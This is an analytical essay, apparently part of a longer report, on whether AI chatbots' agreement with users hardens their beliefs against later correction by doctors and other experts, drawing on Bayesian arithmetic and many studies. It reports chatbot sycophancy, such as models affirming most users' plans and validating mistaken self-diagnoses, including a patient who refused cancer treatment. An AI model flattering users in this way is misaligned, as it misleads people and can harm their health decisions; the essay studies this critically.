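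Even so, the right belief after the same objection from the same doctor could be anywhere from 20% to 68%, depending on which chatbot the woman used. Distrusting the chatbot can also be a mistake. If it agrees with only 10.7% of people who are wrong, a woman who dismisses its agreement as flattery ends at 20% when she should be at 68%, a bigger error than the one in the example.

### Do people overrate an AI's agreement?

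In experiments by Rathje and colleagues, people who talked to sycophantic chatbots about politics saw them as unbiased. That kind of misjudgement would lead someone to use 4.5 where 1.8 is correct.

An experiment with a much terser AI suggests the opposite. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, showed 377 people photographs of faces and asked how likely it was that each person was over 21. An AI then labeled each face "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their answer. They revised it a good deal when the AI contradicted a strong belief, but barely at all when it confirmed one. On average, an "over 21" verdict had no detectable effect on people who already put the probability above about 62%.

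The AI's verdicts did not depend on anyone else's, so its agreement was real evidence. Even a modest likelihood ratio of 1.8 would justify raising one's confidence from 70% to about 81%. Half the participants learned how accurate the AI was and how often it gave each verdict, and they showed the same pattern as the others. The experiment shows that people don't automatically give an AI's agreement too much credit, though a two-way verdict on a photograph is very different from a warm conversation that supplies arguments, and no human objected afterwards.

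Doctors can also underuse a capable AI. Brodeur and colleagues compared their results with those of an earlier experiment on six diagnostic cases, in which access to GPT-4 barely improved doctors' answers. Doctors with conventional resources had a median score of 74%, doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored 76%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

### A higher final belief doesn't prove that she discounted the doctor

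In every row of the table, the woman gives the doctor's objection its full weight. This is easiest to see using the logarithm of the odds, because multiplying the odds by a ratio adds the ratio's logarithm. In base 2, even odds are 0, each doubling of the odds adds 1, and an objection with a ratio of 1/4 subtracts 2.

| | Log-odds before the objection | Log-odds after | Change | Change in percentage points |
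|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 0 | −2 | −2 | −30 |
| Chatbot's agreement judged correctly | 0.82 | −1.18 | −2 | −33 |
| Chatbot's agreement overrated | 2.17 | 0.17 | −2 | −29 |

The woman who ends at 53% therefore listened to her doctor just as much as the woman who ends at 20%. She made her mistake earlier, when she let the chatbot change her belief too much.

Percentage points are a poor measure of how much weight someone gives a correction. After the same objection, two people can both divide their odds by four, yet one drops 30 points while the other, who started at 95%, drops only 12, to about 83%.

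Now imagine a second woman who really discounts the correction. She judges the chatbot correctly, so she is at 64% when she walks into the appointment, and she also ends at 53%. Her log-odds have moved by only 0.65, about a third of what the objection warranted. The two women now hold the same belief for different reasons, and a survey after the appointment would show no difference between them. The first should learn how often the chatbot agrees with people who are wrong, but the second already knows this and needs different help, because she has underrated her doctor.

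### Why a trusted AI lowers the advisor's weight

With numerical estimates, adding a personal AI does reduce the advisor's weight, even if everyone reasons well. In Liu and Sinchaisri's model, introduced in the first section, the weight falls from r_A/(1 + r_A) to r_A/(1 + r_A + r_P). If the trust values r_A and r_P are both 1, it falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

Her trust in the advisor, r_A, is the variance of her own prior divided by the variance she attributes to the advisor's errors. If she thinks the advisor's typical error is half the size of hers, r_A is 4, because variance is the square of the typical error. Her trust in the AI, r_P, is defined the same way. Without the AI, she gives an advisor with an r_A of 4 a weight of 80%. This falls to 67% if she thinks the AI is as accurate as she is, and to 44% if she trusts it as much as the advisor. Her trust in the advisor is the same in all of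 these cases, but the advisor's recommendation gets less weight because she has more evidence to consider.

If the AI only repeats her estimate back to her, she counts her own opinion twice. The figures below follow from the model and show how much accuracy she loses as a result. Each is the expected squared error of her final answer, as a share of what it would be if she relied on herself alone. In every case, the advisor's errors are unrelated to hers.

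| | No AI | AI with independent errors | AI that echoes her |
|---|---|---|---|
| She, the advisor and the AI all seem equally accurate (r_A = r_P = 1) | 50% | 33% | 56% |
| The advisor and the AI both seem much better than she is (r_A = r_P = 4) | 20% | 11% | 36% |

In the first row, an echo does little damage. Real chatbots fall between the two extremes, and with these equal weights she still gains from the AI as long as the correlation between its errors and hers is below 0.75. This supports the view that giving the human somewhat less weight is harmless or even helpful.

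The second row is more worrying. A novice who mistakes a flattering chatbot for an expert, and then hears from a real expert, ends up with nearly 80% more squared error than if she had never used the chatbot. Most patients are closer to this position. They know much less than their doctors, so they have the most to lose from counting their own opinion twice.

### The City Manager Game

In Liu and Sinchaisri's forecasting experiment, 69 participants played a city manager as part of a university course and forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a municipal grant programme. The researchers wrote recommendations in advance and labelled them as coming from the city's "enterprise" AI, a personal AI or a human expert.

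When participants saw only one recommendation, they gave it a weight of 0.65 if it came from the enterprise AI and 0.55 if it came from the personal AI or the human expert. The margins of error are wide, and a different way of averaging puts the human expert slightly ahead of both AIs, so the ranking is unreliable. When participants saw recommendations from both AIs, they gave the enterprise AI a weight of 0.37 and the personal AI 0.28, leaving 0.35 for their own forecast.

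The direction of the result fits the model. If we estimate participants' trust from the single-source rounds, the model predicts weights of about 0.46 for the enterprise AI, 0.30 for the personal AI and 0.24 for their own forecast. Participants gave their own forecasts somewhat more weight than that, but the estimates are so imprecise that the difference may be noise. Everyone also completed the rounds in the same order, and the tasks differed between rounds, so the sources were not the only thing that changed.

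The more serious problem for the question of human correction is that the two-source rounds paired two AIs, rather than a human expert and an AI. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether people give a human expert less weight when an AI is also present.

People also varied widely in how often they obtained advice from a second source. In ten rounds, participants had to type a code to see the personal AI's advice. Twenty of the 69 never obtained it, and three obtained it every time. An advisor therefore often can't know whether someone has already seen an AI's advice.

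Liu and Sinchaisri mainly study how an advisor might respond, and their answer is to exaggerate. Suppose the decision maker's own estimate is 100, the right answer is 140, and the trust values are all 1. An advisor who wants her to end at 140 has to recommend 180 if she uses no AI, and 220 if an AI has given her an estimate of 100. In the experiment, an enterprise AI that offset the personal AI's error in roughly this way lowered the average final error from 30.3 to 24.9, but the difference could be due to chance. A doctor who tried this would be overstating the danger, and a patient who found out would have good reason to discount the next warning.

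### Agreement counts only if the AI could have disagreed

The obvious reply is that an AI that echoes its user adds little independent evidence, like the hand-picked examples in Batista and Griffiths's analysis. In the headache example, the chatbot's agreement justifies giving the doctor's objection less weight only to the extent that the chatbot would have disagreed with the user if she had been wrong. If it agrees with everyone, the ratio is 1, and she should believe exactly what she would have believed after hearing the doctor's objection alone. Giving the doctor less weight anyway is a form of correlation neglect, which means treating sources that share information or errors as if they were independent. There is some evidence that radiologists also make this mistake.

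This reply states the view's main condition rather than refuting it, and users can help meet that condition. They can describe their symptoms without saying what they suspect, which brings them closer to the conditions under which o1 and MAI-DxO did so well. They can also ask a question in both directions. Batista and Griffiths give the example of asking a chatbot whether films are getting longer or whether they are getting shorter, and they expect an affirming answer either way. A user who gets a yes to both questions can tell that neither answer is reliable.

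Facts are a partial exception. If a chatbot tells the woman that headaches are a listed side effect of her drug, she can check the claim, and it is relevant even if the chatbot mentioned it to please her. The problem is then the facts it left out, which her doctor is well placed to supply.

Multiplying the two ratios also assumes that the doctor's objection and the AI's agreement are separate pieces of evidence. If the doctor has read the chatbot's answer and can show where it goes wrong, the answer should no longer count for much, however reliable the chatbot usually is. This is roughly what happened to Joe Riley's Perplexity report after his oncologist and two of the researchers it cited gave their views on it.

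Even if we ignore that and count the report as strong evidence, he should not have been nearly certain when he refused treatment. If we start from even odds, give the report a generous likelihood ratio of 4.5, and give each of the three doctors' objections a ratio of 1/4, his odds come to 4.5/64, or a belief of about 7%. The true figure should be higher because the doctors had read much of the same research, so their objections overlapped. But it would take a great deal of overlap to bring it back to near certainty.

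A patient has a better case for resisting correction if she gave an AI her full records without mentioning her own theory, and it suggested a diagnosis that her generalist had not considered. If the generalist then dismisses the diagnosis without giving a reason, she should become less confident in it, but she could reasonably ask for a test before giving it up.

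## The view that AI leaves human authority intact or strengthens it

A patient who asks her doctor for a test because a chatbot suggested it still leaves the decision to the doctor. Some researchers think most people use chatbots this way, to understand an illness and decide what to ask, while still treating the doctor as the authority. AI may even make them more willing to accept the doctor's judgement if it has already explained that judgement or talked them out of a mistaken idea. A more modest version of the view is that people like chatbots a great deal but that this has little effect on what they do.

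Chatbots have not replaced doctors in the United States. In a poll by KFF (2026), a health policy organisation, 80% of adults had sought health information from a professional in the past year and 32% had sought it from AI. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) reports a survey of 5,660 adults, in which 84% of recent AI health users still saw a provider, 14% skipped a visit because of what the AI told them, and 46% felt more confident about talking to a provider. But patients who see a doctor may not believe what the doctor says, and added confidence can help them argue with the doctor as well as understand the advice.

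### When the chatbot corrects the patient first

Ding and Wang (2026) give the fullest account of this view in *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*. They interviewed 48 Chinese adults who had used AI to interpret symptoms, then surveyed 546 people. One interviewee had persistent stomach pain and suspected a virus that was in the news. The AI gave recent meals as a more likely cause, and so did the doctor. The patient became more willing to accept the diagnosis and reported trusting the doctor more.

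The patient had good reason to. The invented chatbot from the previous section agrees with 90% of people who are right and 51% of people who are wrong, so it disagrees with 10% and 49% of them. Its disagreement therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.10/0.49, or about 1/5. That makes it slightly stronger evidence than the doctor's objection, at 1/4, and much stronger than the chatbot's agreement, which multiplies the odds that the user is right by only 1.8. A chatbot that agrees with half of its mistaken users can still prepare the other half very well for a correction.

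The table applies this to patients who are wrong. Each starts out 50% sure, hears the doctor's objection and gives it full weight. Without a chatbot, each would end up 20% sure.

| | Final belief if the chatbot agreed (51% of them) | Final belief if it disagreed (49%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who judge the chatbot correctly | 31% | 5% | 18% |
| Patients who think it agrees with only 20% of people who are wrong | 53% | 3% | 28% |

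If mistaken patients know how readily the chatbot agrees, using it leaves them, on average, slightly closer to the truth than the doctor's objection alone would. If they overrate its agreement, they end up further from the truth on average. A study that reports only averages could find no harm even though half of the patients had become harder to correct.

Real chatbots may do better than the invented one. In the experiment by Manoranjan and colleagues, simulated patients pressed a wrong diagnosis, but the models still ranked a different diagnosis first in about 77% of conversations. So a mistaken patient may be more likely to see the doctor after a chatbot has offered another explanation than after it has agreed with them.

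### Explanation and preparation

Ding and Wang's interviewees also turned to AI after appointments, when the doctor had been brief or technical. Some became less suspicious that the doctor was overprescribing once they understood the reasons for a test or drug. Others used AI to prepare for appointments. One had a flare-up of gum disease at night, and the AI mentioned irrigation, which flushes out the infected area. The next day the dentist recommended pulling the tooth. The patient was afraid of having it pulled and asked to try irrigation first, and the dentist agreed. By a strict measure, the patient gave the dentist's first recommendation little weight, but the dentist still made the decision, and made it knowing more about the patient.

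The survey results also support this view, but they are much weaker evidence than they appear. People who rated the AI's explanations one point higher on a five-point scale reported about half a point more trust in doctors. In Ding and Wang's statistical model, 0.10 points of this difference was associated with the AI and the doctor agreeing, 0.13 with understanding the doctor better, and the remaining 0.25 with neither.

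Everyone in the survey had used AI, so it compares people who think highly of AI with people who don't, rather than users with non-users. Ding and Wang did not adjust for age, health or anything else. Their six main scales all correlated with one another, at 0.44 to 0.63, which could mean that some people rate everything favourably. Ding and Wang also did not require the AI chat and the doctor's visit to be about the same illness. Someone could have asked a chatbot about a rash and seen a doctor about back pain, so the chatbot would not have confirmed or explained the doctor's diagnosis.

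*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial, which avoids most of these problems. The trial assigned 2,069 patients and carers at two Chinese hospitals to three groups. Before seeing a specialist, one group used a chatbot called PreA alone, another used it with help from staff, and the third did not use it. PreA took a medical history and suggested possible diagnoses and tests. People who used it alone rated communication with the doctor at 3.99 out of 5, against 3.44 for those who had not used it. They also found the doctor more attentive (3.87 against 3.36), even though their consultations were over a minute shorter.

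This is the best experimental evidence that talking to an AI first can improve a consultation. But the doctors received a report from PreA before each visit, so the benefit may have come from informing the doctor rather than preparing the patient. PreA's reports also contradicted the doctors' notes in fewer than 6% of cases, and Tao and colleagues did not measure whether patients accepted what they were told. The result may not extend to ordinary chatbots either, since *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that giving patients a chatbot before a hospital visit reduced their compliance and satisfaction.

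### Patients who check the chatbot against the doctor

People with cancer have strong reasons to look for a more hopeful answer than their doctor's. For *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients*, Alemdar, Çolak and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people in Türkiye who had been diagnosed less than six months earlier. The patients mostly used ChatGPT, often between receiving a test result and seeing someone who could explain it. One woman uploaded her biopsy report and learned from the chatbot that she had cancer.

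These patients generally judged the AI against their doctor. A 34-year-old woman with breast cancer trusted the chatbot more over time because it usually told her the same things as her doctor, but she still trusted her doctor more. Her account suggests that Ding and Wang's survey results could also mean that trust in doctors leads people to think well of a chatbot that agrees with those doctors.

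Another woman could not sleep after reading a chatbot's answer. Her doctor contradicted it with a more reassuring picture, and she believed the doctor and stopped asking chatbots about illness. But the chatbot had frightened her rather than agreed with her, and accepting the correction brought relief, whereas for Joe Riley it meant starting a treatment he did not want.

Such interviews are likely to make patients look more deferential than they are, for two reasons. The first is that the interviewer was an oncologist who was treating some of them, and few people will tell their own oncologist that they prefer ChatGPT. Alemdar and colleagues tried to limit this by inviting criticism and leaving the analysis to colleagues who were not treating the patients. They could do less about the second problem, which is that they recruited people who had come to the clinic for treatment or follow-up,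 and so missed anyone whom a chatbot had persuaded to stay away.

### People prefer the AI's advice but donate the same

An experiment on charitable giving supports the more modest version of the view. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision by text with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and the rest decided without a discussion. The people who received advice also stated a provisional amount before the chat.

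Participants rated the AI much higher than the human advisors on seven-point scales, at 5.64 against 4.35 for trustworthiness and 5.82 against 4.45 for rationality. Yet average donations were £25.8 after talking to the AI, £28.3 after talking to a person and £30.4 without advice, and neither these differences nor those in participants' confidence were statistically significant. If people can rate an advisor this highly without acting differently, high ratings for sycophantic chatbots are poor evidence that users will ignore other people.

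However, the human advisors were other participants, not experts. They wrote an average of 65 words, compared with 525 for the AI, and about a third of the people they advised did not believe they were talking to a human. The preference for ChatGPT over these advisors is therefore weak evidence about whether people would prefer it to a doctor.

Although the difference was not significant, the published figures imply that the AI could have changed donations by between a cut of about £10 and a rise of about £1, compared with no advice. A £10 cut would be a third of what people gave without advice.

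The AI also had little opportunity to change anyone's mind. When asked directly how to split the £97, the same model gave the full amount to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, it suggested donating an average of £36.7, almost the same as the human advisors' £35.9. Maier and colleagues think it adapted to the user's perspective. It affirmed the user's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisors, and never challenged anyone outright.

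The human advisors challenged people in only 3% of conversations (four or five in total). The experiment therefore had plenty of AI validation but almost no human correction, and nobody received one after the other. Deciding to keep £70 rather than donate it is also not a mistake that an expert could point out, so these results may not carry over to a patient who has misread her symptoms.

### Trusting the nurse and doubting the advice

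In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) varied only the label on the advice. They showed 1,502 American adults conversations in which a fictional patient got advice from a human nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. In scenarios about cholesterol and chest pain, people rated the advice's credibility at 3.53 out of 5 when it was attributed to the human nurse, 3.13 for the AI nurse and 3.21 for ChatGPT. They were also more inclined to think the patient should follow the human nurse's advice.

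So a qualified human has an advantage, as this view predicts, but it is fragile. Some participants read intuitive advice, such as going to the emergency room with chest discomfort. Others read advice that was accurate but surprising, such as treating the discomfort as acid reflux because a heart attack was unlikely. The intuitive advice scored 3.46 and the surprising advice 3.12, a gap about as large as the one between the human nurse and the AIs. The gap between intuitive and surprising advice was wider for chest pain than for cholesterol, and labelling the advice as the human nurse's did not significantly reduce it.

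A correction usually surprises the person who receives it, and it could be more surprising after a chatbot has spent half an hour supporting the opposite idea. A patient might then trust her doctor as much as ever and still find this particular advice hard to believe. Surveys of trust in doctors would not detect this.

The average also doesn't show how people like Riley, who was wary of medicine before he used a chatbot, responded. Landrum and colleagues measured medical scepticism with statements such as "I understand my health better than most doctors do". More sceptical people rated the AI nurse as more competent, though the correlation was weak (0.18), and there was no such link for ChatGPT. Participants were also judging advice to somebody else, so accepting it had no consequences for them.

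### When the AI and the doctor disagree

Ding and Wang's interviewees rarely described serious conflicts between the AI and the doctor. One of the few involved a patient with radiating pain. The AI said it could be shingles, but the first doctor saw no rash and recommended a breast examination. The examination found nothing wrong, and a second doctor confirmed that shingles can cause such pain. The patient still relied on doctors, and a doctor settled the matter, but the AI's opinion had helped to reduce the patient's trust in the first doctor. The patient seems to have been right to listen to the AI.

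*When AI Disagrees* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested how 135 American adults reacted when an AI agreed or disagreed with a doctor. An AI playing a human doctor ran a short stress-management session, recommended a type of therapy and then consulted a second AI. When the second AI agreed, people found the recommendation more credible but thought the doctor lazier. When it disagreed, they saw more medical uncertainty and trusted the doctor less. These effects appeared only among people who found the "doctor" human-like. Penn State's *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* adds that disagreement created more uncertainty among people who believe machines are more accurate and objective than humans.

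The process that strengthens a doctor's authority when the AI agrees can therefore weaken it when the AI disagrees. The experiment did not test false confirmation, however, because the second AI contradicted the doctor without supporting anything the patient already believed.

People asked what they would do about such a conflict tend to want more evidence. In *Patients’ Perspectives on the Implementation of AI in Radiological Diagnostics*, a focus group study, only one participant would have trusted an AI's diagnosis and gone ahead with treatment. The young people in *Children and adolescents‘ views on artificial intelligence in pediatric healthcare* preferred a third opinion or further tests, though some of the older ones leaned towards the AI if doubts remained. These answers are sensible, but the question was hypothetical and the participants had no diagnosis of their own to defend.

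A doctor can also explain why the AI was wrong, but only if she knows the patient used it. Many of Ding and Wang's interviewees hid this and presented the AI's suggestions as their own thoughts, as did some of the cancer patients in Türkiye. They had some reason to fear a bad reaction. When one man with stomach cancer showed his doctor what the chatbot had written, the doctor threw the paper down in front of him and told him to let ChatGPT examine him. But most of Ding and Wang's interviewees who mentioned the AI found their doctors constructive and got fuller explanations as a result.

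## Whether agreement raises confidence and lowers the weight of later advice

The hardening view claims that a chatbot's agreement makes people surer of what they already think, and that people who are surer yield less when someone objects. The view that resistance can be reasonable is compatible with both claims. The view that AI leaves human authority intact implies that any effect on later corrections is weak. Psychologists studied both claims with human advisors long before people consulted chatbots. They have much better evidence that agreement raises confidence than that the added confidence causes resistance.

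### Agreement changes confidence and leaves the estimate alone

In *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015) asked 27 students to estimate the flying distance between European capitals. The students rated their confidence in each estimate from 1 to 7, saw an advisor's figure, and then gave a final estimate and a new confidence rating. A computer produced the advisor's figure by shifting the student's own estimate up or down by between 5% and 75%, but the students believed it came from someone who had ranked seventh out of 100 people on the same task.

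When the advice was closest to their own estimate, the students kept that estimate about 80% of the time, and their confidence rose most. The gain in confidence shrank as the distance between the advice and the estimate grew, and it disappeared at a distance of about 35% to 40%. The same pattern appeared when 31 other students estimated the calories in various foods.

The weight of advice measures how far people move their estimates toward the advice, so it doesn't capture any confidence they gain from agreement. Somebody who guesses 1,000 km, hears 1,050 and stays at 1,000 scores 0, the same as somebody who rejects the advice. If the advice matches the estimate exactly, the formula divides by zero. Researchers who recorded only changes of opinion could therefore conclude that agreeing chatbots had no influence, even if the chatbots had made everyone more certain.

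The students' extra confidence was reasonable, given what the researchers had told them. If a stranger who is good at a task independently gives an estimate within 5% of someone's own, that person's estimate is probably not far off. But this advice contained no new information about the distance between the cities, because the computer had only copied the student's answer with a small change. Someone who treats a chatbot's repetition of her opinion as independent confirmation makes the same mistake, even though no researcher has deceived her.

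Schultze and colleagues' results also suggest some care in using the weight of advice to compare how people respond to corrections. Once the advice was more than moderately far from the students' own estimates, its weight slowly declined as the gap grew, but the students still moved further in absolute terms. For example, a weight of 0.4 on a gap of 20 produces a move of 8, while a weight of 0.3 on a gap of 60 produces a move of 18. If a chatbot pushes a patient's estimate away from her doctor's, she may give the doctor's advice less weight simply because it is now further away. She could then look more stubborn even if she moves further than she would have without the chatbot.

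### Advisors who agree because someone selected them

*Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision* (Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky, 2008) examined how people respond to opinions that agree because of how they were selected. Participants estimated the calories in foods, then revised their estimates after seeing other people's. According to Schultze and colleagues, each participant saw three advisors' estimates. For some judgements, the researchers drew the advisors at random from earlier participants. For others, they picked advisors whose estimates were particularly close to the participant's own.

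People made more accurate final estimates after the random opinions, but they were more confident after the selected ones. They were also much more likely to keep their first estimate when the researchers had selected the advisors.

Suppose a woman guesses that a meal has 200 calories when it has 300. Three advisors chosen at random say 260, 310 and 340. If she averages all four numbers, she gets about 278, which is much closer to the truth, but the spread makes her doubt her answer. Three advisors chosen because their guesses are close to hers say 190, 205 and 215. Her average is then about 203, and she feels sure of it because all three nearly agree with her.

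Yaniv and colleagues' explanation for the result is that people notice whether opinions are consistent but neglect how they came to be consistent, which is a form of correlation neglect. Every opinion in the experiment was genuine, just as every example in Batista and Griffiths's number game was correct. A chatbot can create the same kind of consensus by finding three real articles that support what its user said. The user may be right to trust each article but wrong to treat the three as independent evidence.

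Some people try to protect themselves by asking several AIs. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports an experiment with panels of AI advisors on three tasks. When the whole panel agreed, participants' final answers matched the panel's 94% to 99% of the time in one set of conditions. With one dissenting AI, this fell to between 79% and 90%. A unanimous panel deserves that much deference only if its members make different mistakes, which is doubtful for chatbots trained on much the same text.

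A single dissenter reduced conformity even when outnumbered, which is mildly encouraging for human correction. However, the dissenter was another AI and gave its opinion as part of the panel's advice, whereas a doctor usually objects after the patient has heard the agreement and perhaps made up her mind.

### Whether disagreement counts for less

The hardening view would be stronger if people also gave more credit to agreement than to disagreement. Kappes, Harvey and colleagues (2020), in *Confirmation Bias in the Utilization of Others' Opinion Strength*, found that they did in a betting task. Participants judged whether each of 175 properties was on sale for more or less than a stated price, and bet between 1 and 60 cents on each answer. Later, in a brain scanner, they saw an answer and bet that they believed came from a partner they had met, and could change their own bet. An algorithm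 actually chose the partner's responses and made the partner agree half the time.

On average, people raised their bets by 7.94 cents when the partner agreed and lowered them by 3.57 cents when the partner disagreed. They raised their bets more when an agreeing partner had bet a lot, but the size of a disagreeing partner's bet made no significant difference. Inattention doesn't explain this, because people remembered the bets of disagreeing partners as well as those of agreeing ones. If patients behave the same way, a doctor who is certain they are wrong would influence them no more than one with mild doubts.

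An even-handed reasoner would have gained as much confidence from agreement as they lost from disagreement. Participants were right 52% of the time, barely better than chance. If the partner had been equally good and made unrelated errors, agreement would have raised a participant's chance of being right from 52% to 54%, and disagreement would have lowered it to 50%.

But the task let people change their bet but not their answer, so someone whose partner had completely convinced them they were wrong could only cut the bet to 1 cent. This limited how far disagreement could lower bets, especially when the first bet was small.

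In *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026), 81 people, mostly under 35, read descriptions of a patient's symptoms, chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then heard a recorded AI recommendation, which named a diagnosis and gave a short reason for it, and could change their answer. The AI confirmed each person's first choice in four cases and contradicted it in four, which gave 324 trials of each kind.

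| | AI confirmed | AI contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the diagnosis | 1.2% | 45.7% |
| Average change in confidence | +0.96 | −0.09 |
| Change among people who kept their diagnosis | not reported separately | −0.36 |
| Change among people who switched | not reported separately | +0.24 |
| Average time to decide | 2.7 seconds | 6.0 seconds |

Half of the recommendations came in a warm, human-like voice and half in a flat, machine-like one. Participants heard the difference clearly, but it had no significant effect on any result. Cheng and colleagues found something similar when they told some people that a human had written an AI's advice.

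Röthlingshöfer and colleagues conclude that people showed confirmation bias as well as a tendency to defer to the AI. People changed their diagnosis 45.7% of the time after the AI disagreed and 1.2% of the time after it agreed. This difference is not evidence of confirmation bias, because hardly anyone has a reason to abandon a diagnosis that an advisor has just endorsed. The researchers rely more on the confidence ratings, which rose by almost a point after agreement and barely moved after disagreement.

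Those confidence ratings are misleading because they don't always refer to the same diagnosis. If a person switches from food poisoning to appendicitis and reports the same confidence as before, her rating shows no change even though she has lost most of her confidence in food poisoning.

To estimate roughly how much this could matter, suppose everyone starts 60% sure and each point on the scale is worth 10 percentage points. After confirmation, the average participant rises to about 70%. After contradiction, people who keep their diagnosis fall to about 56%, and people who switch are about 62% sure of the new diagnosis, which leaves at most 38% for the old one. Across all the contradicted cases, belief in the original diagnosis falls by at least 12 points on average, more than it rises after agreement. This doesn't prove that disagreement had the larger effect, because the minimum fall is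 smaller if people start out less sure, but it does show that the averages in the table can't establish that agreement did.

The photograph experiment by Kovach and colleagues avoided the problem because participants could cross from one answer to the other on a single probability scale. They also had money at stake on their accuracy. The asymmetry was reversed in this experiment, with 99.7% of participants moving at least as far towards the AI when its verdict contradicted their belief more strongly.

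Results from the number game support the same conclusion. But the AI in Kovach and colleagues' experiment gave no reasons, and people who already think something is 90% likely can't raise their estimate much. Whether agreement or disagreement influences people more probably depends on the task and on how researchers measure influence.

In the self-diagnosis experiment, participants abandoned their own diagnosis almost half the time after a single spoken objection of two or three sentences, and 79% of the 81 participants did so at least once. This may be the experiment's most important result for human correction. However, participants were diagnosing somebody else's illness, and most were recruited from the researchers' extended networks, so a patient defending a theory about her own body could be much harder to persuade. The researchers didn't score any diagnosis as correct, so some participants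 may have been wrong to give way. No participant heard agreement with a diagnosis and then an objection to it.

### Confident people yield less, for good and bad reasons

People who start out more confident are harder to persuade. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports two experiments in which participants talked with an AI assistant that was helpful, unhelpful or a mixture of the two. In the experiment without feedback, the odds that a disagreeing assistant would persuade a participant fell by about 24% for each extra 10 percentage points of initial confidence. A participant with a 50% chance of being persuaded would have a chance of about 43% if she were 10 points more confident, and about 31% if she were 30 points more confident.

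The disagreement came from an AI, so the slope may be different when a human disagrees, but there is some reason to expect people to respond similarly. When Liu and Sinchaisri gave people one recommendation at a time, the average weight of advice was 0.44 for a human expert, 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.38 for an organisation's AI.

Kappes and colleagues also found that people with higher initial bets updated less (a correlation of −0.47). The 60-cent limit could explain part of this, since someone who has already bet 55 cents can add only 5 more when a partner agrees. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite a more worrying 2020 result by Rollwage and others, in which high confidence in a perceptual decision weakened the brain's processing of later evidence against it. A confident person would then have a stronger prior belief and also get less out of the new evidence.

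However, good reasoning would also produce a correlation between confidence and resistance to advice. People who know the capital of Australia are confident about it and rightly refuse to change their answer. If a chatbot raises someone's confidence without adding to her knowledge, she might resist as firmly as someone who knows the answer, or she might give in at the first serious objection because she has no solid evidence for her belief. To find out which, researchers have to change people's confidence and then give everyone the same advice.

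### Pairs who had judged together

Julia Minson and Jennifer Mueller came closer to testing this in *The Cost of Collaboration* (2012). They had 252 people make nine numerical estimates, alone or in pairs. The participants then saw estimates from other individuals or pairs and could revise their own.

Pairs gave the advice a weight of about 0.20, compared with 0.32 for individuals. Members of pairs were more confident, which statistically accounted for the difference. Their revised estimates would have been significantly more accurate if they had given the advice as much weight as individuals did. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Two Heads Are Not Always Better Than One*, Minson warns couples choosing a mortgage or a car that they may still need outside help even if they feel good about a joint decision.

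Someone who has talked a decision through with a chatbot may likewise feel that they have already had a second opinion, and may then give less weight to another person's advice.

Schultze, Schulz-Hardt and Andreas Mojzisch objected in 2013 that pairs ought to give outsiders less weight than individuals should. They counted a pair's estimate as two opinions, so a single outsider adds a third and should get a third of the weight. An individual should give a single outsider half. By this standard, pairs and individuals discounted advice about equally.

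Minson and Mueller (2013) replied that the members of a pair had not formed independent opinions, because they had talked before either settled on a number. The pairs' joint estimates were off by an average of 40.4 percentage points, while averaging the estimates of two people who had worked separately gave an error of 34.4 points.

Minson and Mueller also calculated how much weight on the advice would have led people to the right answer. The table compares both standards with the weight people actually gave it.

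| Who judged | Who advised | Weight they gave | Ideal if a pair counts as two independent opinions | Ideal calculated from the actual errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Individual | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Individual | Pair | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Pair | Individual | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Pair | Pair | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

On average, pairs fell short of the critics' standard by slightly less than individuals did (0.22 versus 0.26), but they fell short of Minson and Mueller's standard by twice as much (0.32 versus 0.16).

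Minson and Mueller have the stronger argument about their own participants, because the pairs' estimates were no more accurate than those of individuals. The critics are still right in principle that if the two members had written down separate estimates and then averaged them, they would have had a good reason to listen less to anyone else. The pairs' mistake was understandable, since most people would expect a pair to be more accurate than an individual, and these participants had no way to check.

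The experiment is still only indirect evidence about confidence. People were randomly assigned to work alone or in pairs, but working in a pair changes more than confidence. For instance, a person may be reluctant, out of courtesy, to abandon a number that a partner helped to choose, and that reason doesn't apply to a chatbot. The pairs also didn't necessarily start out agreeing, so the experiment tests joint judgement rather than validation.

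### When the partner is an AI that tends to agree

The critics' principle can be extended to partners who are only partly independent. Suppose a person and her AI are equally accurate and she averages their two estimates. Let *r* be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. She then hears from an equally accurate human whose errors are unrelated to theirs. The weight that minimises her expected squared error is:

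ideal weight for the human = (1 + *r*) / (3 + *r*)

If the AI's opinion is fully independent of the user's, the human adviser should get a third of the weight, as the critics say. If the correlation between the two opinions (*r*) is 0.5, the adviser should get 0.43. If the AI only repeats what the user thinks, *r* is 1 and the adviser should get half, the same as if the user had never consulted the AI.

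A sycophantic chatbot is therefore likely to be a worse partner than the people in Minson and Mueller's pairs, who had their own opinions. In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, for example, ChatGPT affirmed most people's plans, though that doesn't give a value for *r*. An AI that gives its estimate before hearing her estimate could have a much lower *r*, and she would then be right to give the human's advice less weight.

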